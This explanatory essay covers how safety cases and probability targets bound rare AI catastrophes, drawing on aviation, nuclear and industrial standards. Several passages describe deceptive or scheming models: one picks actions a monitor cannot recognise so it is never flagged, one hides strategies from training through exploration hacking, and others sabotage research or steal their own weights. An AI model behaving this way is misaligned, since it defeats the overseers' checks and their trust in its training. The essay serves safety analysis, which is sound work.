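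Suppose a deceptive model would cause a catastrophe on one input in a billion, and C flags each catastrophe with probability one in a million. C would be worthless as a filter because it would miss 99.9999% of catastrophes. But the probability that C flags an output from this model is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability for a benign model might be far lower. If mechanistic estimation could measure probabilities this small, researchers could tell the two models apart without ever seeing C flag an output.

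Meeting a budget is harder than telling two models apart. If C catches each catastrophe with probability at least c, the true failure probability is at most the flagged probability divided by c. If c is one in a million, the flagged probability must be at most 9 in 10²¹ to guarantee that the assistant meets its budget of 9 in 10¹⁵.

C must have some chance of recognising every catastrophe. If it has no chance of recognising certain catastrophic actions, and a deceptive model can identify them, the model can take only those and keep its flagged probability at zero, however high C's average catch rate is on other catastrophes. False alarms can also hide the difference between the models, as they can on a very wide test distribution.

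The Alignment Research Center would start by building C from a weaker, trusted model. To compensate, this model could take longer to think, question the stronger model about its plan, run experiments, and flag anything it didn't understand. Flagging whatever it didn't understand would reduce misses but add false alarms. To make C more reliable, the Center hoped to check whether an action looked benign because it was benign or because the stronger model had chosen it to look that way. This check is mechanistic anomaly detection, so the plan for better detectors depends on research that is on hold.

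### The most pessimistic plausible theory

A monitor could also predict harm instead of looking for anomalies. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that uses many theories of how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guardrail rejects the action if the highest probability among the plausible theories exceeds a limit. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, it judges one action at a time, so nobody has to check every possible input in advance.

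Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight based on its initial plausibility and how well it has predicted the data. To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is a made-up example with four theories and one proposed action:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted chance of harm | Kept if α is at most |
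|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01% | 0.091 |
| C | 0.009 | 1% | 0.0090 |
| D | 0.001 | 50% | 0.001 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is 0.06%. With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps A and B and reports 0.01%, which is below the average. With α at 0.005, it also keeps C and reports 1%. With α at 0.0005, it keeps all four and reports 50%.

Bengio and colleagues prove how small α has to be. Let w be the weight of the true theory before any data arrive, and let r be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If

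α < r × w,

then with probability at least 1 − r, the true theory stays among the plausible ones at every step. The highest prediction is then never below the true chance of harm. If all four theories in the example started with equal weight, w is 1/4. An α of 0.05 gives a guarantee with only 80% confidence, 0.005 gives 98%, and 0.0005 gives 99.8%. Asking for more confidence admits more theories. Once α is no larger than the smallest weight of any theory, the guardrail keeps them all and its answer is the worst case over theories, much as a budget below the smallest input probability gives a worst case over inputs.

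The guarantee covers the whole deployment, so r is subtracted once from the lifetime target. If the guardrail rejects every action with a reported chance of harm above h, the chance of any harm in T uses is at most r + Th. For the assistant, a 1% target could be split equally between r and Th, with r = 0.5% and h about 5 in 10¹⁵.

Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions, with rewards that depend on an unknown string of ten bits. If a reward is too high, the agent "explodes" and the episode ends. The 1,024 possible strings are equally likely at first, so 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005. The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and the agent often exploded. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward.

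A realistic theory of the world would need far more than ten bits. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, 99% confidence requires α below about 10⁻³⁰³. Almost any theory that the data haven't ruled out would then count as plausible, and just one that predicts disaster is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor demonstrating safe behaviour might help limit it.

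## What a safety case can claim about very rare catastrophes

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its author splits this overall claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The evidence might include a million tests without a failure, a proof about one component and a monitor with a measured miss rate, none of which shows by itself that the whole system is safe.

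For the valve controller, the overall claim might be that the chance of a catastrophe in three years is at most 1%. Engineers could divide that risk like this:

| Cause | Chance in three years |
|---|---|
| The controller responds wrongly to a valid command | 0.1% |
| A sensor gives a false reading | 0.4% |
| An intruder sends commands | 0.3% |
| Something the engineers didn't think of | 0.2% |

The total risk is at most the sum of the individual risks, 1%, by the union bound. If a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail together, the engineers can instead multiply the safeguards' failure probabilities, but only if they can justify treating the failures as independent.

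Of these four numbers, the sensor figure could come from the service records of thousands of similar sensors, but the last two are judgements, so the total is a judgement too. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty "about the world". The next toss of a fair coin is uncertain in the first sense, and no amount of study will help anyone predict it. Uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is of the second kind, and tossing it many times reduces it.

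Analysts can measure a failure rate of one in a thousand by observing a system, but they can almost never measure a rate of 10⁻¹², because nobody has observed trillions of uses. They instead derive such a figure from assumptions, so it expresses how strongly they believe the system is safe and is only as reliable as the derivation.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs", A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is flawed". Then

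P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A).

A risk assessment provides only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The total probability of catastrophe also includes the chance that the argument is unsound and a catastrophe occurs.

Suppose an analysis puts the chance that the general assistant ever causes a catastrophe at 10⁻¹², and the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The real risk then depends on how dangerous the assistant would be if the analysis were wrong:

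| Chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in a billion | 2 × 10⁻¹² |

The calculated figure makes a visible difference to the overall risk only in the last row. In the second row, lowering the figure from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²⁰ would change the overall risk by about one part in a million, while reducing the chance of a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would halve the overall risk.

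Assuming that one argument in a thousand is seriously flawed is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics and knew the stakes were high, but their model left out the reactions of lithium-7. As a result, the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

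A safety argument for a particle accelerator failed in a subtler way. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in the United States, physicists considered whether it could produce a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, reasoning that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years. But the argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, far higher than the risk they estimated.

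The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument for its safety. Nobody could observe a planet's destruction from that planet, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they estimated the probability of catastrophe at below 10⁻¹² per year. That is reassuring, but the estimate depends on a model of how planets form and on parts of the original analysis.

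*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that figure must be many orders of magnitude higher.

Ord and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. That would be fair for a calculated risk of 50%, but the true risk can be much higher than 10⁻¹² and only very slightly lower. Another is that the formula forbids everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. A third is that their own argument might be flawed. Even someone who is 90% sure that it is should raise a calculated risk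 of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷, if the method would have given 10⁻⁶.

A second argument can reduce the doubt but never remove it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. A later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would decay, that any that did not decay would probably be harmless for another reason, and that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Arguments that share an assumption help less, as do monitors that share a blind spot.

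### Systems that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to make a useful claim that testing could not establish. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two separate systems for shutting down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults. Regulators required it to fail on at most one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could reasonably argue that its design has no faults.

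Littlewood and Rushby call such a system *possibly perfect*. A perfect system never suffers a critical failure, however long it operates, leaving aside failures from worn-out hardware. Perfection is a worst-case guarantee over every situation that can arise in service. Nobody can be certain that a system is perfect, so the assessors give a probability that it is.

Let A be the complicated system and B the simple one, and suppose either can shut the reactor down. A fails on a random demand with probability p, and B is imperfect with probability r. A catastrophe requires A to fail and B to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. If p and r are known, learning that B has a fault somewhere reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. So

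Pr[both fail on a demand] ≤ p × r.

With p = 1/10,000 and r = 1/100, the bound is their product, one in a million. Assessors can't multiply two ordinary failure rates this way, because a demand that is difficult for one system is often difficult for the other. They can multiply p by r because r is the probability of a permanent fact about B, not a failure rate.

That also helps with the lifetime target. If B is perfect, the pair never fails, so the chance of *any* failure is at most r, however many demands the reactor makes. A developer with a 1% target and a suitable B needs to be 99% sure that B is perfect. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* gives two reasons for making claims about that probability, one of which is the need to judge whether a single system will get through its whole life without failing.

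In practice, assessors don't know p and r, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into one probability, C, and assume that both systems certainly fail if there is one. The bound becomes roughly

C + p × r.

They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C. British assessors often reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, regardless of the calculation, and Britain's civil nuclear guidance sets a limit of 10⁻⁵ for common causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, the bound in the example rises from one in a million to 11 in a million. Making B a thousand times more trustworthy would then reduce the bound by only about 9%.

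Passing tests can strengthen the belief that a system is perfect. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use Bayes' rule to update the probability of perfection as a system keeps working without failure. To see how much this can help, suppose engineers are 90% sure that the valve controller has no fault, and it then passes as many random tests as it will later have uses. What is the chance that it ever fails in service?

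If a faulty controller would fail often, the tests would have exposed it. If it would fail very rarely, it will probably get through its service life as well. The worst case is in between, where a faulty controller has about an even chance of passing all the tests and about an even chance of failing later. The chance of failure in service is then

(0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 2.6%.

No other failure rate gives a noticeably higher result. With four times as many tests as uses, the worst-case chance of failure is below 1%. Engineers who initially considered every failure rate equally plausible would need 99 times as many tests as uses.

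The argument depends on the initial 90% confidence, which has to come from the simplicity of the design, a proof or some other analysis. For the 20-bit controller, checking all million commands would justify even more confidence. The main remaining doubts would be whether the engineers specified the wrong behaviour and whether the controller has some hidden memory. Nobody has comparable grounds for 90% confidence that a general assistant has no failing input. A simple device, such as a mechanical stop that limits how far a valve can open, can still protect against some physical harms the assistant might cause, but no simple device can recognise every dangerous plan or piece of code.

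### One shared fault and a trillion uses

Every copy of the assistant has the same weights, so one flaw affects all of its 1.1 trillion uses. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that it contains a fault that something will trigger exactly once in three years. Averaged over all uses, the probability of catastrophe is

0.001 / (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ per use.

A failure probability of 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ per use is below one in a quadrillion, but the lifetime risk is still 0.1%. The per-use figure is just the lifetime risk divided by the number of uses, so it didn't require evidence from a quadrillion uses. Anyone who doubts the 0.1% should doubt the per-use figure just as much.

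The average can also make a system look far worse than it is. Suppose that the fault, if it exists, causes a catastrophe on one use in a million:

| How failures arise | Average probability per use | Expected failures in three years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% chance of a fault triggered once | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Independently | 10⁻⁹ | 1,095 | practically certain |
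| 0.1% chance of a fault triggered on one use in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 1,095 | 0.1% |

The last two rows have the same average failure probability and the same expected number of failures, but one system will almost certainly cause a catastrophe and the other almost certainly won't. The system in the last row easily meets a 1% lifetime target, even though its average is 110,000 times the per-use budget of 9 in 10¹⁵. To bring that average within the budget, its developer would have to put the chance that the fault exists below one in 100 million. We shouldn't be that confident in any argument about a general assistant. For shared faults, it is better for the developer to state and defend the lifetime claim directly, as "a 99.9% chance that no such fault exists".

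The two kinds of failure also call for different precautions. If failures are independent, halving the number of uses roughly halves a small lifetime risk. If the assistant will fail once someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, halving the number of users does little to reduce the risk, because the remaining users will see the news too. A year without accidents is also weak evidence against a fault whose trigger hasn't yet appeared.

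### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to base an AI safety case on a theory of training, and it allows for some errors from the start. It describes a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

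The agent learns through *debate*. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the systems accordingly. This is meant to help people judge work that they couldn't check unaided, because each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game about as well as possible.
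2. Systems that play it that well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Buhl and colleagues support the second claim by comparing debate with an ideal process that would examine every possible argument and counterargument. That process would take far too many resources to run, so the case needs a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers. It also needs evidence that human judges don't make systematic mistakes.

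The first claim depends on the agent not underperforming on purpose. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear finished while better play was still possible, and the limit on errors would no longer follow. Buhl and colleagues therefore need a guarantee that the model is not passing up large rewards in this way. They suggest several possible tests, such as freezing one debater and training the other to beat it, but say nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

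The fourth claim rests on counting. Let Z be the number of bad actions needed for successful sabotage, and suppose the agent takes n actions in a session, each bad with probability at most ε. The average number of bad actions is then at most nε, so

Pr[at least Z bad actions] ≤ nε / Z.

The chance that a session contains Z or more bad actions is at most nε/Z, because a higher chance would by itself push the average above nε. This bound, Markov's inequality, holds even if the agent coordinates its bad actions. With 10,000 actions and an ε of 0.1%, the average is 10 bad actions per session. The chance of sabotage is then at most 1% per session if it takes 1,000 bad actions, and at most 20% if it takes 50. Independent errors would reach 50 less than once in 10¹⁸ sessions, but a scheming agent has good reason not to spread its errors at random. Buhl and colleagues therefore treat each error as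 the worst action available.

For a single catastrophic act, Z is 1 and the formula becomes the union bound. In this example the bound is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Keeping the risk to 1% in one session would require an ε of one in a million. Keeping it to 1% over the assistant's 1.1 trillion uses would again require an ε of 9 in 10¹⁵, about 100 billion times stricter than 0.1%.

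The third claim fails as well, because retraining comes too late if an agent waits for one good opportunity to do something irreversible. Buhl and colleagues say that their sketch works only where harm takes many bad actions, and that this probably won't be true of the most dangerous systems. They hope to extend it by checking many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, or by developing ways to find the contexts in which a model would misbehave. They also think early systems could do valuable safety research in settings where a few errors are tolerable, but that current techniques can't yet support a strong safety case even for those settings.

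### Why Anthropic wrote a risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that this risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". They called the document a "risk report" because "safety case" might suggest that the company had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance, when they were only describing the level of risk they saw.

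Bowman (2025) gave another reason in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project. In other industries, a safety case usually implies rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics on how often things fail. AI safety doesn't have these yet.

The team had planned to rely on three largely independent arguments: the model would be too weak to cause a catastrophe, it wouldn't want to cause one, and the company would stop it if it tried. The first was already doubtful, because models can do "quite scary things" without monitoring. The third needed monitoring that no leading developer had fully built. Bowman found the second nearly convincing, but couldn't rule out a rare failure in which something in one conversation makes the model depart from its normal character. Bowman gives this rare trigger as the reason a high-assurance case is hard to make.

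The team described nine ways the model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own weights, and argued against each separately. This took about six months. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report with access to unpublished evidence. Both agreed with the conclusion but questioned some of the arguments.

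Later reviews were more mixed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. But METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. The section on that topic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought revealed little about the overall risk. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also corrected a small error, clarifying that testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

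When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in August 2026, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". It did so because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, not because anyone had measured a higher rate of catastrophe.

The August report has a more formal structure than the first one. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post that explains it, Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. For each it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely safeguards are to fail, and then multiplies the three:

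| Kind of misalignment | How likely it is | Expected harm | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already observed | High | Low | Low |
| Severe, unknown, present in most situations | Very low | Not given | Somewhat low |
| Severe, unknown, only in certain contexts | Less certain than the row above | Low | Low |

The third kind includes rare triggers. Anthropic admits that its evidence is weaker here because such behaviour seldom appears. Part of its argument is that current models aren't capable enough to carry out a catastrophic plan.

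Much of the argument rests on the claim that models are unlikely to be able to get around oversight without leaving evidence. This claim is why the lack of evidence for severe misalignment is a good sign. If it is false, misalignment is more likely than it seemed and the safeguards are weaker, so several factors are wrong at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three factors is 1%, which gives a product of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the claim is false, and each factor would then be 50%, that possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.5³, or about 0.1%, which is more than a thousand times the original product. This added term plays the same role as C in Littlewood and Rushby's formula.

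The LessWrong post criticizes parts of the report as unconvincing, such as the argument that its eight pathways cover all the important risks. According to the post, that argument amounts to little more than the company having tried hard to think of others. The post also praises the attempt to set out the reasoning formally. If the report had given only a verdict of "low", outsiders would have had no specific claim to challenge.

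### Is high assurance realistic?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that companies will make high-assurance safety cases for the systems that need them most. Greenblatt suggests a total existential risk below 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime as an example of high assurance. If, within four years, a company builds AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Greenblatt gives less than a 20% chance that leading companies will make such a case.

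One obstacle is security, because the case would have to show that even the most capable states couldn't steal the model. The other is deceptive alignment, which Greenblatt calls scheming. Greenblatt imagines an optimistic outcome, perhaps 15% likely, in which all the evidence looks good and the estimated chance of scheming falls to 3%. Even then, further arguments would have to reduce the risk by a factor of about 12. Showing that the company could contain a scheming model might help, but Greenblatt sees a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction this way would be infeasible at an acceptable cost.

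Greenblatt also distinguishes an 80% chance that a system is safe from an 80% chance of being able to show that it is safe. The first may be much easier to achieve. A model could have no dangerous trigger, and its developer might still be unable to justify more than 97% confidence that it has none.

Greenblatt doesn't expect companies that can't make a safety case to stop development, and thinks that a more responsible company often shouldn't stop if less careful rivals would carry on. In that situation, an honest estimate of the risk may be more useful than an attempt to prove safety. Anthropic's choice of a risk report fits this view. Bowman reports that the work also had practical benefits, such as revealing a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the nine pathways.

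Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who are specialists in safety engineering, make a different complaint in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without many of the practices behind it. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when design begins and maintain it until the system is retired. They identify hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and record who accepts the remaining risk. British regulation requires them to keep reducing risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

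Feakins and colleagues argue that most AI safety cases are meant to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft, by contrast, is safe because of thousands of engineering decisions, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case is only a formal approval of a decision the company has already made. They see the same worry in Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases can distort how developers think about evidence. They reply that developers making a proper case would collect evidence of risk throughout development.

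This criticism applies to some of the AI work more than the rest. Training is the central evidence in the debate sketch, and Anthropic's pilot led the company to change how it trains models so that their reasoning would be easier to monitor. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some AI researchers discuss earlier stages of development, but find the discussion too brief. Their own example covers development, release and later monitoring for two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with weapons of mass destruction. It leaves the measured results blank, and they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for general-purpose AI.

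## How to choose a catastrophe-probability target

For decades, regulators of aircraft, industrial machinery and nuclear reactors have set probability targets for rare catastrophes. These targets are expressed in different units and based on different kinds of evidence, so anyone applying one to AI has to convert it first.

### Aviation: one in a billion per flight hour

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, explains in *System Design and Analysis* (2024) how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe. The FAA classifies a failure as catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each kind of catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. This corresponds to an average probability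 of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each a hundredth of that limit.

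The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, so the total allowed probability is higher. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 6% chance of ever happening. If there really were 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, all exactly at the limit, the fleet would have six catastrophes on average. The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals.

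To be approved, an aircraft system must also have no part whose failure alone could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This rule is a worst-case guarantee over a small set of cases. A system with 10,000 parts has 10,000 single failures, which engineers can consider one by one, but about 50 million pairs. The FAA accepts probabilities for combinations of failures if the manufacturer can show that the failures are independent. Otherwise, they count as a single failure.

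The FAA treats design errors differently from worn-out parts. Engineers may be able to find the design errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively. For a complex system, they may instead use "development assurance", a disciplined process of checking the requirements, the design and the finished product, more rigorously where the consequences of failure are worse. This process doesn't measure the probability that a bug remains.

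Two of the FAA's rules about averages would also suit AI. If a failure can happen only in certain phases of flight, the manufacturer can't lower its probability by averaging over the whole flight. If designers intend an aircraft to land in fog, the analysis should usually give fog a probability of 1. Likewise, a developer who expects attackers to write prompts should give that a probability of 1.

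### Industrial safety systems: per demand or per hour

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*, of which level 4 is the strictest. According to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, level 4 means a probability of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per demand, or between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour.

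The per-demand figure is for systems that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reproduces IEC guidance on deriving it by dividing the tolerable accident rate by how often the system must act. If a plant needs its shutdown system once in ten years and can tolerate one accident in 100,000 years, the system can fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Dividing a lifetime target by the number of uses gives a per-use budget in the same way.

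IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) also sets a lowest target for a single safety system, 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC regards these as the limits of what relatively complex systems can achieve at present, and says that simpler systems may do better.

Engineers can measure the failure rates of parts that wear out. Design mistakes, however, cause *systematic failures*, which Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines as failures with a deterministic link to some cause that people can remove only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or something similar. A flaw in an AI model's weights fits this definition. The IEC concedes that the probability of systematic failures generally can't be quantified, but it still lets a manufacturer claim the numerical target after meeting all the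 standard's requirements. The claim is therefore partly evidence of good practice, and the number means little if a developer adopts it without that practice.

Converting units changes how strict a target looks. A 1% lifetime target over three years is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in level 2, for both the valve controller and the general assistant. The assistant's limit of 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per use looks extreme only because people use it 42 million times an hour. If its limit were 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit per use would be 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

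### Nuclear power: per person and per reactor-year

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes how it arrived at its reactor safety goals in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. In 1983 it adopted a trial objective of fewer than one large core melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With 100 reactors, that would allow an average of one a century.

The final 1986 policy dropped this objective and instead compared the risks from a reactor with the other risks people face. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A similar limit applies to cancer deaths within ten miles. The commission thought people with so little extra risk would have no special reason to worry about living near a reactor.

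It also proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. A very small probability is usable as a target only when everyone knows which event it refers to, so this guideline needed a definition of "large". NRC (1998) recounts that staff studied the problem and concluded in 1993 that they couldn't develop the guideline without making it stricter than the health goals.

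To show that a plant meets the goals, analysts trace possible chains of failures and estimate the probability of each. The NRC uses the mean estimate but also wants to know which uncertainties matter most. Its goals don't replace its ordinary regulations, and it doesn't license a plant based on these estimates alone.

### What numbers exist for AI

AI has no targets as established as these. The most explicit figure is Ryan Greenblatt's example of high assurance, a total existential risk below 0.25% over an AI company's lifetime. If the company released only one assistant, with 1.1 trillion uses, the limit would be 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per use. If it released ten such assistants and divided the risk equally, the limit per use would be a tenth of that.

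Other proposals don't specify a number. The safety case based on debate has an error limit, ε, but doesn't give a value for a real deployment, and the guardrail that uses many theories lets the user set its limit on harm. Anthropic's risk reports grade the risk in words, such as "low". A word can work as a target if it has a definition, as "extremely improbable" does in aviation. Without one, "low" could mean 1% or 0.01%, and the per-use budget would differ by a factor of 100.

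Governments have mostly set numerical thresholds for things other than the probability of a catastrophe. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers catastrophic risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. Neither law sets a maximum acceptable probability of a catastrophe.

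### How to justify a number

The simplest policy is a fixed limit. Everyone knows it in advance, and a developer can't change it after seeing the results. But if the limit is far lower than anyone can demonstrate, developers will be tempted to produce calculations that nobody can check.

Another policy is to keep reducing risk for as long as the cost is reasonable. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed spending up to $5 million to prevent each early death and $1 million to prevent each later death from cancer. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 1,000 people immediately, and a developer can halve its probability from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent five deaths on average, which justifies spending up to $25 million at the committee's rate. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the same reduction would justify spending up to $25 billion.

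This rule has no upper limit on risk, since it permits even a large risk if reducing it would be too expensive. The panel therefore applied it only to plants that already met fixed limits. The rule also depends on the estimated probability, so an estimate 1,000 times too low makes the justified spending 1,000 times too low. In 1986 the panel worried that cost-benefit calculations would dominate safety decisions.

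A regulator can instead compare the system with its alternatives. The NRC wants the risks of nuclear power to be "comparable to or less than" those of competing ways to generate electricity. The panel estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed limiting a reactor to 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two.

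For AI the comparison is harder to make. Greenblatt's point about less careful rivals is one such comparison, and it can justify releasing a risky model if the alternative is a worse one. But if every company compares itself with its most reckless competitor, they can all pass while the total risk grows. Not deploying is also an alternative, with no risk of a catastrophe caused by that model.

The strictest policy is to refuse deployment without a proof. This is sensible for the valve controller, because the proof takes a millisecond, but it amounts to a ban on general assistants, because nobody can write down exactly what to prove. Some people would accept a ban, but they should argue for it directly instead of setting a target that sounds achievable.

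For large-scale catastrophes, the most defensible choice seems to be a fixed upper limit combined with a duty to keep reducing the risk below that limit. This stops a developer from trading away safety entirely, without rewarding anyone for stopping exactly at the limit. Developers should be required to provide proof wherever doing so takes little effort.

### Assuming the worst and guaranteeing against it

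People who demand proof often reason about worst cases. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for doing so.

One reason a very small failure probability may not be enough is that something is working against you. Suppose ten clever people check an unaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers. The AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, even if harmful plans are a tiny share of all possible plans. Shlegeris thinks that in this situation we need systems that "we can strongly argue are infallible".

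Training is different, because it isn't optimized to produce a dangerous model. If half of the models it might produce are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one. The risk depends on how common dangerous models are, not on whether one could exist. Shlegeris admits confusing these two cases until shortly before writing the post.

When dividing a lifetime target, a developer can give a share to the chance that training produced a model with a dangerous flaw, because that chance is an ordinary probability. Once such a model exists and is looking for an opportunity, its own failures are no longer random, and neither are those that human attackers provoke. The developer needs strong evidence about the model that training produced, but doesn't have to prove that no training run could go wrong.

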